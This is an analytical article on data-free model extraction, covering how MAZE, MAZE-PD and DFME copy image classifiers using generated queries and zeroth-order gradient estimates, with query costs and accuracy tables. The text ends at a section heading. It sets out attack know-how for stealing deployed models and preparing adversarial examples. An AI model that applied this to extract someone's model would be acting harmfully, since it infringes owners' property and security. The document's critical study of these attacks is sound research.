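# Data-free model extraction: stealing image classifiers with generated queries and estimated gradients

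## Copying an image classifier without any of its data

Data-free model extraction is a method of copying an image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows. The attacker can send images to the classifier, called the victim, and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it and has neither its training images nor any that resemble them. The attacker therefore makes the queries with a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into images. The victim's outputs are used to train a second classifier, the clone (also called the "student" or "substitute"), until the two behave much alike. The attacker trains the generator during the attack too.

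In older extraction attacks, the attacker collected surrogate data (real images other than the victim's own), had the victim label them, and trained the clone on the labelled images. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 papers on copying the behaviour of image classifiers. Most experiments in those papers used fewer than 50,000 queries, while the data-free attacks usually needed millions. Whether doing without data is worth that many queries depends on how hard the data is to get and how much each query costs, both of which vary considerably between victims.

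### What the attacker sees and wants

A company can keep a classifier on its own servers and sell predictions over the web, so that an attacker pays for each query, or it can ship the model inside a device that the attacker owns. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) describe both settings in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. On their project page, Cake Lab's *Data-Free Model Extraction*, they say the threat is greater for on-device models because an attacker can typically send them any number of queries at no extra cost. In both settings, the attack assumes that the model's weights stay hidden.

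How much the attacker learns from a query depends on the form of the answer. A classifier with $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and then converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

The victim's answer is a soft label if it gives all $K$ probabilities and a hard label if it names only the most likely class. There are intermediate forms, such as the top five classes with their scores, but nearly all the work on data-free extraction deals with soft or hard labels. Truong and colleagues write that most commercial services return probabilities but not logits. The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. A clone can work if it has enough capacity and a design that suits images, even if it is smaller than the victim. The last element of the threat model is the query budget, the largest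 number of images the attacker may send.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for copying a classifier, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier without the cost of collecting data and training on it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to study the copy in order to attack the original. Having the copy's weights makes it easy to compute adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer, and many of these will also fool the original. The copy can also help the attacker work out whether a particular image was in the original's training set.

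These motives call for different measures of success. Write $V(x)$ and $C(x)$ for the classes that victim and clone give to an image $x$, and take $N$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C(x_i) = V(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is what a thief cares about. Papers often divide it by the victim's own accuracy, and this normalised accuracy makes attacks on different victims easier to compare. Fidelity counts agreement, including agreement on mistakes, and matters more for reconnaissance.

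A clone's accuracy does not determine its fidelity, the share of images on which it agrees with the victim. If the victim is right on 95.5% of test images and the clone on 93.5%, fidelity could be anywhere from 89% to 98%, depending on how much their errors coincide. A fidelity of 100% is in practice out of reach for an attacker who learns from examples. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, by repeatedly training copies of one victim with the same data and procedure. The copies agreed with each other on about 93.4% of test images. Fixing every random choice except those inside the graphics processor raised agreement only to 93.7%. Agreement was far lower on images of uniform noise, between 59% and 66%, so any fidelity figure depends on the images used to measure it.

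Some papers also report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the clone that fool the victim too. It is the most direct measure for an attacker who copies a model to prepare an attack on the original, but researchers have no standard way to measure it. Oliynyk and colleagues compared twelve papers that report it and found that the largest permitted change to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes make high scores easier to get.

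### The test images

Almost all of the evidence comes from small images. CIFAR-10, which 38 of the 47 surveyed papers used, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, reports 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. A classifier that labels every image "frog" therefore scores 10%, which is the baseline for judging a clone's accuracy. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but divides them into 100 narrower classes such as leopard, streetcar and pickup truck. Both datasets come from a larger collection called 80 million tiny images.

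SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Like CIFAR-10, it has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. TensorFlow lists 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. Many of the images contain several digits, and the correct label is the digit in the middle. SVHN is an easier task than CIFAR-10, and the difference is large for an attacker.

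### How much the choice of queries matters

Before proposing an attack without data, Truong and colleagues tested how much an attacker needs data. They trained one victim model on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN, queried each with several surrogate image sets, and trained clones to match the victims' soft labels. Each surrogate set had at most 50,000 distinct images. One came from MNIST, whose 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits they enlarged and copied into all three colour channels. As a control, they also queried the victims with noise, drawing every pixel value from a normal distribution.

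| Images used as queries | Clone of the CIFAR-10 victim (victim: 95.5%) | Clone of the SVHN victim (victim: 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tried |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits | not tried | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The accuracy of a clone of the CIFAR-10 victim depends mostly on the source of the queries. CIFAR-100 images produce a clone within two percentage points of the victim's accuracy, images of house numbers produce one almost thirty points below it, and noise produces one no more accurate than always guessing the same class. If anything, these figures overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The 66.6% for house numbers is the best result over all the training settings that Truong and colleagues tried, and an attacker without labelled test images would have trouble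 telling which setting was best.

The results differ for the SVHN victim. Photographs of frogs and trucks, with hardly a digit among them, produce a clone within 0.2 points of the victim, and noise alone produces one that reaches 84.1%. Truong and colleagues suggest that digit recognition is simple enough for a network to learn even from random inputs. They limit their conclusion to complex tasks, for which similarity to the victim's own data "appears to be critical". That limit is needed because the right-hand column suggests that any set of ordinary photographs will work on SVHN, which leaves an attacker little use for a data-free method. A high score on SVHN is therefore weak evidence of an attack's strength, and CIFAR-10 is the more informative test.

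Why noise should fail so completely on CIFAR-10 is less obvious, but there is a plausible explanation in Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*. They fed 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the networks classified most of them as birds or frogs. An attacker who sends noise then gets nearly the same answer every time and learns almost nothing about where the victim divides, say, cats from dogs. The boundaries between classes seem to lie closer together near real images than out in the noise. (The noise in the two papers differs in kind, uniform in one and normal in the other, so this explains the 10.0% only by analogy.)

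To get a more gradual picture, Truong and colleagues also blended images. They took an image $x_t$ from CIFAR-10, the target, and an image $x_s$ from a surrogate set, and queried the victim with

$$x_{\text{in}} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker sends pure CIFAR-10 images, and at $\lambda = 1$ pure surrogate images. With either SVHN or MNIST as the surrogate, the clone's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. This is good evidence that accuracy falls gradually as the queries move away from the victim's data. But $\lambda$ is a mixing weight for pixels, not a measure of the distance between datasets. A half-and-half blend might be a photograph of a horse with a digit laid over it, which wouldn't appear in a dataset of intermediate similarity. The same $\lambda$ also doesn't mean the same distance for SVHN as for MNIST. Because every blend short of $\lambda = 1$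 still contains part of a real CIFAR-10 image, the experiment doesn't test an attacker who has only a moderately similar dataset. There was also no blending experiment with the SVHN victim, and the table gives little reason to expect the same curve there.

Truong and colleagues therefore argue that a good surrogate set for a complex task may cost nearly as much as training a classifier from scratch. They did not measure that cost, and their own example fits the claim poorly, since CIFAR-100 is free to download and the attacker does not even need its labels. The argument is stronger for victim models whose training images are rare or confidential, such as medical scans, because the attacker has no equivalent of CIFAR-100. Owners also have the most reason to protect these models, but CIFAR-10 is only a stand-in for them.

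Jagielski and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, an attacker who has the victim's training images but not their labels. They used MixMatch, a technique that trains on a few labelled images and on its own guesses for the rest. Their clone of a CIFAR-10 victim reached 87.98% accuracy with 250 queries and 93.29% with 4,000, against 95.75% for the victim. Without the unlabelled images, 250 queries yielded only 53.35%, so the attack needed few queries mostly because the attacker already had the images. They call learning-based extraction hard without natural data, and leave open whether generated images could replace it.

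### Distillation, with data and without

Data-free model extraction borrows from knowledge distillation, a technique that was not developed for theft. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, usually so that the small one can run on cheaper hardware. In the simplest form that *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes, the teacher's owner passes a set of images through it and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

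Probabilities carry more information than a class name. Cho and Hariharan (2019) explain in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that if the teacher gives high probability to several classes, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, where the teacher's answer changes. A student that matches the probabilities learns something about where that boundary is. But trained networks tend to put nearly all their probability on one class, which hides this information. The usual remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature $\tau > 1$ before applying the softmax. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.01 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 5$ they become 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, which makes the ranking of the two less likely classes easy to see. An attacker who has soft labels but not logits can do the same by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and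 rescaling the results to sum to one.

Model extraction with surrogate data is essentially distillation by someone who does not own the teacher. But even owners sometimes lack the training images, because the images are confidential, are too numerous to pass on, or no longer exist. Micaelli and Storkey set out to distil a teacher without any real images. They used a generator to make images on which the student and teacher disagree, since those are where the student still has something to learn.

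They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For teacher probabilities $t_i$ and student probabilities $s_i$, it is $\sum_i t_i \log(t_i/s_i)$, which is zero when the two match. In each round of training, the generator turns a batch of random noise into images, and the teacher and student both classify them. The generator's weights move one step to increase the divergence, and then the student's weights move ten steps to decrease it on the same images. The extra steps let the student catch up on the current batch, so the generator then has to make different images to produce disagreement. In a toy version with points on a plane, the generated points ran along the decision boundaries until student and teacher agreed there, then moved to new regions.

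Nothing in this procedure makes the images look like photographs. Early in training they resembled coarse textures, and after about a tenth of the run most had become high-frequency patterns with little meaning to a human eye. The student still learned to classify real images. On CIFAR-10, a student trained from a teacher with 94.73% accuracy reached 83.69%, slightly better than the 81.25% it reached by distillation with 200 real images per class. This was clearly below the 91.04% that the same student architecture reaches with ordinary training on all the real images. On SVHN, the data-free student scored 94.06%, against 95.88% for distillation with the full training set.

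Micaelli and Storkey altered real test images step by step until the student's prediction changed to another class, recording at each step the probability that student and teacher gave to the new class. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two probabilities was 0.22 for the data-free student and 0.68 for a student distilled from real images. On SVHN, the gaps were 0.09 and 0.64. The data-free student was less accurate but a better guide to how the teacher responds to deliberate alterations, which matters for reconnaissance. Their experiment could not show whether the same is true of a clone made without access to the teacher's internals.

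### The game and the missing gradient

Put in the terms of an attack, with the victim $V$ as teacher, the clone $C$ as student and a generator $G$ fed with noise $z$, the procedure is a game between two networks over a single quantity:

$$\min_{C}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\, C(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $V$ and $C$ stand for the full output vectors, no longer just the top class. $\mathcal{L}$ is the disagreement between them, measured for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random draws of noise. The attacker alternates between adjusting the generator to raise this average and adjusting the clone to lower it, while the victim stays fixed. The scheme resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Truong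 and colleagues point out that such a generator has a fixed target, the distribution of the real images, whereas here the target moves whenever the clone improves. Real images can be reused once the victim has labelled them, but a generator that keeps changing needs fresh answers in every round. Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 rounds for CIFAR-10. If each round used only a hundred images, that would come to eight million queries. An owner distilling a model pays only for computing time, but a customer of a prediction service would be billed for the queries.

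There is a more basic difficulty. Networks learn by gradients: one computes how the loss would change with each weight, and shifts the weights accordingly. For the clone this works without any help from the victim. The victim's output on a given image does not depend on the clone's weights, so the attacker can treat it as a constant, like a label in a textbook exercise. The generator's weights affect the loss only through the image $x = G(z)$, and the effect of the image on the loss has two parts:

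$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V} \;+\; \left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}$$

The attacker owns the clone and can compute the term on the right exactly. The other term contains $\partial V/\partial x$, which describes how each of the victim's outputs would respond to a small change in each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, with ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, that is a table of 30,720 numbers, and computing it in the normal way means running backwards through the victim's layers. Micaelli and Storkey had the teacher on their own machine and could do so. (They also had the student imitate the teacher's internal activations, which a thief cannot see either; leaving this out cost about two points of accuracy on average.)

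Truong and colleagues cite earlier work on data-free distillation which held that the generator needs the teacher's gradient at the start, when a randomly initialised student gives it no useful signal. MAZE and DFME, the first attacks to play this game against a closed victim, therefore estimate the victim's term rather than drop it, using the victim's answers to slightly altered images. Each estimate uses up part of the query budget.

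## MAZE: training a query generator on estimated gradients

Before MAZE, an attacker with no images could do little more than send the victim random noise, which works on simple tasks such as reading MNIST digits but fails on CIFAR-10. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) presented the first data-free attack that produced accurate clones of deeper networks on harder tasks. In the game between generator and clone, the attack measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it needs a victim that returns soft labels. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2020 and at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2021. Several later attacks reuse its method of estimating the generator's gradient, and others try to avoid the queries this requires.

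### Going through the image

Since the generator's weights $\theta$ affect the disagreement $\mathcal{L}$ only through the image $x = G(z)$, the chain rule splits the gradient that the generator needs into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

The factor $\partial x/\partial\theta$ describes how the image changes with the generator's weights. It depends only on the generator, which the attacker owns, so backpropagation computes it exactly. Only $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, which describes how the disagreement changes with each pixel value, depends on the hidden victim. MAZE estimates this factor from the victim's outputs and backpropagates the estimate through the generator as if it were exact.

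An attacker could instead nudge the generator's weights directly and record how the disagreement changes. Kariyappa and colleagues found this impractical because a generator can have millions of weights, and the number of queries needed for a usable estimate grows with the number of values being nudged. Nudging images involves far fewer values, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. It also gives more information per query. A nudge to the weights alters every image the generator makes, so with a batch of 128 images, the attacker would use 128 queries to learn the slope of the average disagreement in a single direction. Nudging each image separately gives 128 different slopes with the same number of queries.

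Truong and colleagues use the same step in DFME and credit MAZE for it. Because a nudged image can fall slightly outside the range of pixel values the victim accepts, DFME applies the nudge just before the generator's last operation, a hyperbolic tangent that maps every value to the range from −1 to 1.

### The forward-difference estimator

Take an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values and a direction $u$, a list of $d$ numbers scaled to have length 1. The attacker queries the victim with $x$ and with $x + \epsilon u$, where $\epsilon$ is a small step, runs both images through the clone as well, and computes the forward difference:

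$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon} \;\approx\; u^{\top}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

This is a single number, the slope of the disagreement in direction $u$, and it carries no information about slopes at right angles to $u$. MAZE draws $m$ directions at random, with every direction equally likely, multiplies each slope by its direction and by $d$, and averages the results:

$$\hat g \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

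The factor $d$ may look arbitrary, but a short calculation produces it. Write $g$ for the true gradient. If the step is small enough, each term of the sum is $d\,(u^{\top}g)\,u$, which equals $d\,uu^{\top}g$, so everything depends on the average of the matrix $uu^{\top}$ over random directions. Its off-diagonal entries are products $u_j u_k$ of two different coordinates. These are negative as often as positive and average zero. The diagonal entries are the squares $u_j^2$, which add up to 1 because $u$ has length 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Hence

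$$\mathbb{E}\big[uu^{\top}\big] = \frac{1}{d}\,I, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[d\,uu^{\top}g\big] = g .$$

Without the factor, the average would be the true gradient shrunk 3,072-fold.

The estimate is nearly unbiased, but not fully, because the step has a finite length. Its average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the original function's average over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around that point (Farzin, Pun and colleagues, 2026, *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation*). If the original function is smooth, the error is small. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that the forward difference differs from the true slope by at most $\epsilon/2$ times the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. MAZE uses $\epsilon = 0.001$.

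Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that when the step is very short, noise in the system can swamp the difference between the two function values. MAZE's step is short enough for this to matter. A length of 0.001 spread over 3,072 pixel values comes to about 0.00002 per value, while the 256 levels of an 8-bit image are about 0.008 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. If the attacker had to send 8-bit image files, $x$ and $x+\epsilon u$ would be identical in all but a few values.

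The victim's answers have to be just as precise. Where the gradient has length 1, a step of this size typically changes the disagreement by about 0.00002, and that change disappears if the service rounds its probabilities to two or three decimals. So with MAZE's settings, the estimator needs a victim that accepts unrounded pixel values and returns nearly unrounded probabilities. A model inside a device that the attacker owns is more likely to do both than a web service. The attacker could lengthen the step, but that would make the estimate more biased.

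### How noisy the estimate is

An estimator can be right on average and still be badly wrong each time. With $m = 1$ the estimate is $d\,(u^{\top}g)\,u$, which always lies along $u$, a direction that the attacker drew without any knowledge of the gradient. Its squared length is $d^2(u^{\top}g)^2$. Since $(u^{\top}g)^2$ averages $\lVert g\rVert^2/d$, the squared length averages $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2$, and subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves the variance:

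$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = (d-1)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula when the slope along $u$ is known exactly, so no choice of $\epsilon$ can remove this variance. Averaging over $m$ independent directions divides it by $m$. For CIFAR-10 with $m = 10$, the variance is still 307 times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is typically about 17 times as long as the gradient.

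Length matters less than direction, because the attacker can rescale an update through the learning rate. Cheng and colleagues show that the best estimate from $q$ slopes, along random directions at right angles to each other, has an expected squared cosine of $q/d$ with the true gradient. MAZE does not force its directions to be perpendicular, but ten random directions in 3,072 dimensions very nearly are, so the formula carries over. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is then

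$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3072}} \approx 0.018 \;\;\text{for } m=1, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{10}{3072}} \approx 0.057 \;\;\text{for } m=10 .$$

The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one at right angles to the true gradient. MAZE's estimates for an image are typically about 87 degrees off with ten random directions and 89 degrees off with one. Estimating the gradient for a million generator weights from ten random directions would be far less accurate, with a typical cosine of about 0.003.

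The attacker could avoid nearly all of this noise by changing one pixel value at a time. Liu and colleagues note that this gives a lower error, but it takes one direction for every pixel value. For CIFAR-10 that means 3,073 queries per image and 393,344 for a batch of 128. A budget of 30 million queries would run out after 76 updates of the generator.

MAZE's gradient estimates are poor, but they can still train a generator because their errors are random and partly cancel over many estimates. The estimated gradient for an image is nearly right on average, and so is the gradient for the generator's weights, because the step from one to the other is linear. Each update combines estimates from 128 images, each with its own random directions. The learning rate is also low (0.0001 at the start), so many updates accumulate before the generator changes much.

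How much the remaining noise costs is an empirical matter, and Kariyappa and colleagues measured it by opening up the victim and running MAZE with the true gradient. They used reduced budgets, between 1.25 and 20 million queries depending on the victim. The clone's accuracy was 3.8% better on average, and at 30 million queries the difference was negligible. (The paper does not specify whether the runs with true gradients also got back the queries that estimation uses up.)

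Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that their approximation is "reasonably accurate". I don't think the experiment supports quite that.

A single estimate with a cosine of 0.057 is inaccurate. The small gap could mean that the errors cancel over many updates, or that the direction of the generator's updates hardly matters, so almost any changing generator would supply useful queries. A run with a randomly updated generator would have distinguished between these explanations. The runs with different numbers of directions, discussed below, give some evidence that the update direction does matter on harder tasks.

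### One round of the attack

MAZE repeats the same round until the query budget is gone:

1. *Generator training.* The generator makes a batch of $B = 128$ images. The attacker queries the victim with each image and with $m = 10$ nudged copies of it, estimates the gradients, and moves the generator's weights one step towards more disagreement. The number of such steps per round is $N_G = 1$.
2. *Clone training.* The generator makes a fresh batch, the victim labels it, and the clone's weights move one step towards the victim's probabilities. This happens $N_C = 5$ times, with new images each time, and the attacker stores every image with its answer.
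3. *Experience replay.* The attacker draws ten batches from the store and trains the clone on them again, at no cost in queries.

Replay counteracts catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to get worse at old examples while it learns new ones. A clone that forgot would start to disagree with the victim on images it had once got right. The generator would then go back to producing similar images, and the attacker would use more queries to get much the same answers. In Kariyappa and colleagues' experiments, replay improved the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average, more than using the true gradient did.

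The number of queries in a round follows directly from the first two phases:

$$\text{queries per round} = B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big) = 128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$$

Of these, 1,408 go to estimating the generator's gradient and 640 to training the clone. About 69% of the budget therefore produces no training examples for the clone. Some of this looks avoidable. The ten nudged copies of each image are useless as examples because they are almost identical to the original, but the original is itself a new image with a valid label. The published algorithm stores only the images from clone training. Storing the 128 originals from the generator step as well would give the clone a fifth more examples without extra queries.

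A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds, each with one generator update. The attacker uses about 20.6 million of these queries to estimate gradients. The other 9.4 million provide labelled images to train the clone, nearly 190 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. With 5 million queries, the attacker gets about 2,400 rounds and 1.6 million labelled images.

### Results on four victims

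Kariyappa and colleagues attacked four classifiers. One was a LeNet, a small convolutional network of an early design, trained on Fashion-MNIST. The others were ResNet-20 networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign photographs. Each clone was a 22-layer WideResNet that started from random weights. They gave MAZE 5 million queries each for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and 30 million each for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

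They compared MAZE with three other attacks. KnockoffNets queries the victim with surrogate data, which was MNIST for the Fashion-MNIST victim, CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 victim, and CIFAR-10 for the other two. JBDA (Jacobian-Based Dataset Augmentation) starts from 100 real images of the kind the victim classifies and makes more by shifting their pixel values in the direction that raises the clone's loss. The noise attack draws random images from an Ising model, in which neighbouring pixels tend to take the same value. The table gives each clone's accuracy, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

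| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 91.04% | 95.25% | 97.43% | 92.26% |
| MAZE | 81.90% (0.90) | 93.85% (0.99) | 88.31% (0.91) | 89.85% (0.97) |
| KnockoffNets | 47.26% (0.52) | 92.77% (0.97) | 89.86% (0.92) | 82.56% (0.89) |
| JBDA | 62.65% (0.69) | 17.16% (0.18) | 12.80% (0.13) | 25.11% (0.27) |
| Noise | 62.91% (0.69) | 51.86% (0.54) | 38.38% (0.39) | 10.17% (0.11) |

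MAZE's clearest success is its improvement over noise queries. On CIFAR-10, a clone trained on noise is about as accurate as guessing, while one trained with MAZE's generator comes within 2.5 percentage points of the victim's accuracy. However, Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this result, and the highest accuracy they reached was 45.6%.

The comparison with KnockoffNets is less favourable to MAZE than it looks, because MAZE used about 80 to 600 times as many queries. KnockoffNets queried the victim with the training images of one surrogate set, which is 50,000 or 60,000 images. On GTSRB, MAZE still made a worse copy of the traffic-sign classifier with 30 million generated queries than KnockoffNets did with 50,000 free photographs of animals and vehicles.

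MAZE clearly wins on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on both the surrogate attack may have been weaker than it had to be. Handwritten digits did worse than noise against the Fashion-MNIST victim, so they were a poor choice of surrogate. For CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 as the surrogate and reached a normalised accuracy of 0.98, above MAZE's 0.97 and well above the 0.89 in the table. They used different networks and reported the best of several training settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that MAZE beats a well-tuned attacker who has CIFAR-100.

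Kariyappa and colleagues also varied the budget from 0.625 to 30 million queries. MAZE needed about 5 million to reach a normalised accuracy of 0.95 on SVHN and about 30 million on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that larger inputs and harder tasks require more queries. Comparing SVHN with CIFAR-10 supports only the claim about difficulty, since their images are the same size. The results on Fashion-MNIST count against the claim about size. Fashion-MNIST images have only 784 pixel values, yet MAZE did not quite reach 0.90 on them even with 30 million queries (the 0.90 in the table is 0.8996 before rounding), while 1.25 million were enough on SVHN. The Fashion-MNIST victim was also the only LeNet, so the difference could be due to the network as well as the images.

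### How many directions to pay for

More directions give a better gradient but leave less of the budget for everything else. For a CIFAR-10 victim and 20 million queries, the cost formula and the cosine formula give the following:

| Directions $m$ | Rounds | Labelled images for the clone | Typical cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,300 | 14.3 million | 0.018 |
| 5 | 14,200 | 9.1 million | 0.040 |
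| 10 | 9,800 | 6.3 million | 0.057 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 3.8 million | 0.081 |

Adding directions brings quickly diminishing returns, because the cosine grows only with the square root of $m$. Going from ten directions to twenty raises the cosine by about 40% but leaves the attacker with nearly 40% fewer rounds.

Kariyappa and colleagues tried these four values of $m$ on all their victims. With 30 million queries the choice made little difference, so they cut the budgets to 1.25 million for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, 10 million for GTSRB and 20 million for CIFAR-10. Fewer directions were better on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On GTSRB, accuracy improved as $m$ fell from twenty to five but dropped at one. The best value on CIFAR-10 was ten.

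The pattern makes sense if a good generator matters more on harder tasks. An SVHN clone learns a fair amount even from noise, so the attacker does better to use queries on training the clone. On CIFAR-10, estimating the gradient along one direction instead of ten would give the clone more than twice as many labelled images, yet the clone came out worse, which suggests that the direction of the generator's updates matters. Other attacks may need a different number of directions. Truong and colleagues later used just one on CIFAR-10, with a different loss.

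### MAZE-PD: adding a hundred real images

An attacker may have a few real images, but far too few to train on. Kariyappa and colleagues designed a variant for this case, MAZE-PD ("partial data"), and gave it 100 random images from the victim's training set, about 0.2% of the total.

The variant adds a third network, the critic $D$, which learns to give high scores to real images and low scores to generated ones. The difference between the two average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two collections of images are. A penalty on the critic's gradient stops it from inflating the difference by making its scores arbitrarily steep. The generator then minimises

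$$\mathcal{L}_G = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V(x)\,\Vert\,C(x)\big) - \lambda\,D(x), \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

so it earns credit both for disagreement between victim and clone and for images that the critic takes for real. The critic trains for ten steps per round and never needs the victim, so it adds nothing to the query bill.

The images change visibly. MAZE's have no separation between foreground and background. In the examples that Kariyappa and colleagues print, MAZE-PD's resemble a garment, a traffic sign, the number 888 and a car. Normalised accuracy rose to between 0.97 and 1.00 on all four victims, and the clone reached 0.90 with far fewer queries:

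| Victim's task | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | more than 30 million | 2.5 million | more than 12 times |
| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2 times |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 times |

(The 0.675 million should probably be 0.625 million, the smallest budget in the other experiments.) These savings are approximate, because each figure is the first budget on a coarse scale at which the clone passed 0.90. On CIFAR-10, MAZE passed it between 20 and 30 million queries. If MAZE-PD ran on the same scale, it passed between 5 and 10 million, so the true saving could be from two to six times. For GTSRB, the same reasoning gives a range of 16 to 48 times. The results therefore support a large saving on traffic signs, but not an exact factor.

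Even with the hundred images, MAZE-PD needs up to 10 million queries to reach 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, who had all the training images without their labels, needed only 250 to pass that level. MAZE-PD therefore has little use on CIFAR-10, since anyone who can find 100 suitable photographs can find 50,000. It would be most useful against a victim whose data is so scarce that an attacker might get a hundred images but not thousands. Kariyappa and colleagues did not test such a victim, nor an attacker whose hundred images come from outside the victim's own training set.

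## DFME: a different loss and one random direction per image

A few months after MAZE, Truong and colleagues released DFME (data-free model extraction), which they presented at the same conference. DFME also trains a generator and a clone against each other, and it estimates the missing gradient with the same forward-difference method. MAZE measures disagreement between the victim and the clone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities, whereas DFME reconstructs the victim's logits from its probabilities and compares them with the clone's logits. DFME also uses fewer queries per gradient estimate, because it perturbs each image in one random direction instead of ten.

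In each round, the generator makes 256 images, and the attacker queries the victim with each image and one nudged copy of it. The generator then takes one training step to increase the disagreement between the clone and the victim. Next, the clone takes five training steps, each on 256 new images. A round uses 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million allows about 11,200 rounds. DFME has no experience replay, so the clone trains on each image only once. In his master's thesis, *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service* (2021), Truong also assumes that the victim answers every query and that nobody is trying to detect the attack.

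The victims were ResNet-34 networks and the clones were smaller ResNet-18s. The table lists the accuracy of clones trained with DFME, with two variants that each omit one of its components, and with a rerun of MAZE. Normalised accuracy is in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| DFME | 88.1% (0.92) | 95.2% (0.99) |
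| DFME with KL divergence | 76.7% (0.80) | 84.7% (0.88) |
| DFME with uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% (0.77) | 94.4% (0.98) |
| MAZE, rerun by Truong and colleagues | 45.6% (0.48) | 91.1% (0.95) |

Increasing the number of queries by half, to 30 million, raised DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 percentage points, to 89.9% (0.94). These are good results for an attacker with no images, but they are below the 93.5% and 96.0% that the same researchers got by querying with free photographs. DFME, like MAZE, therefore makes sense only where no good surrogate images exist.

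### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

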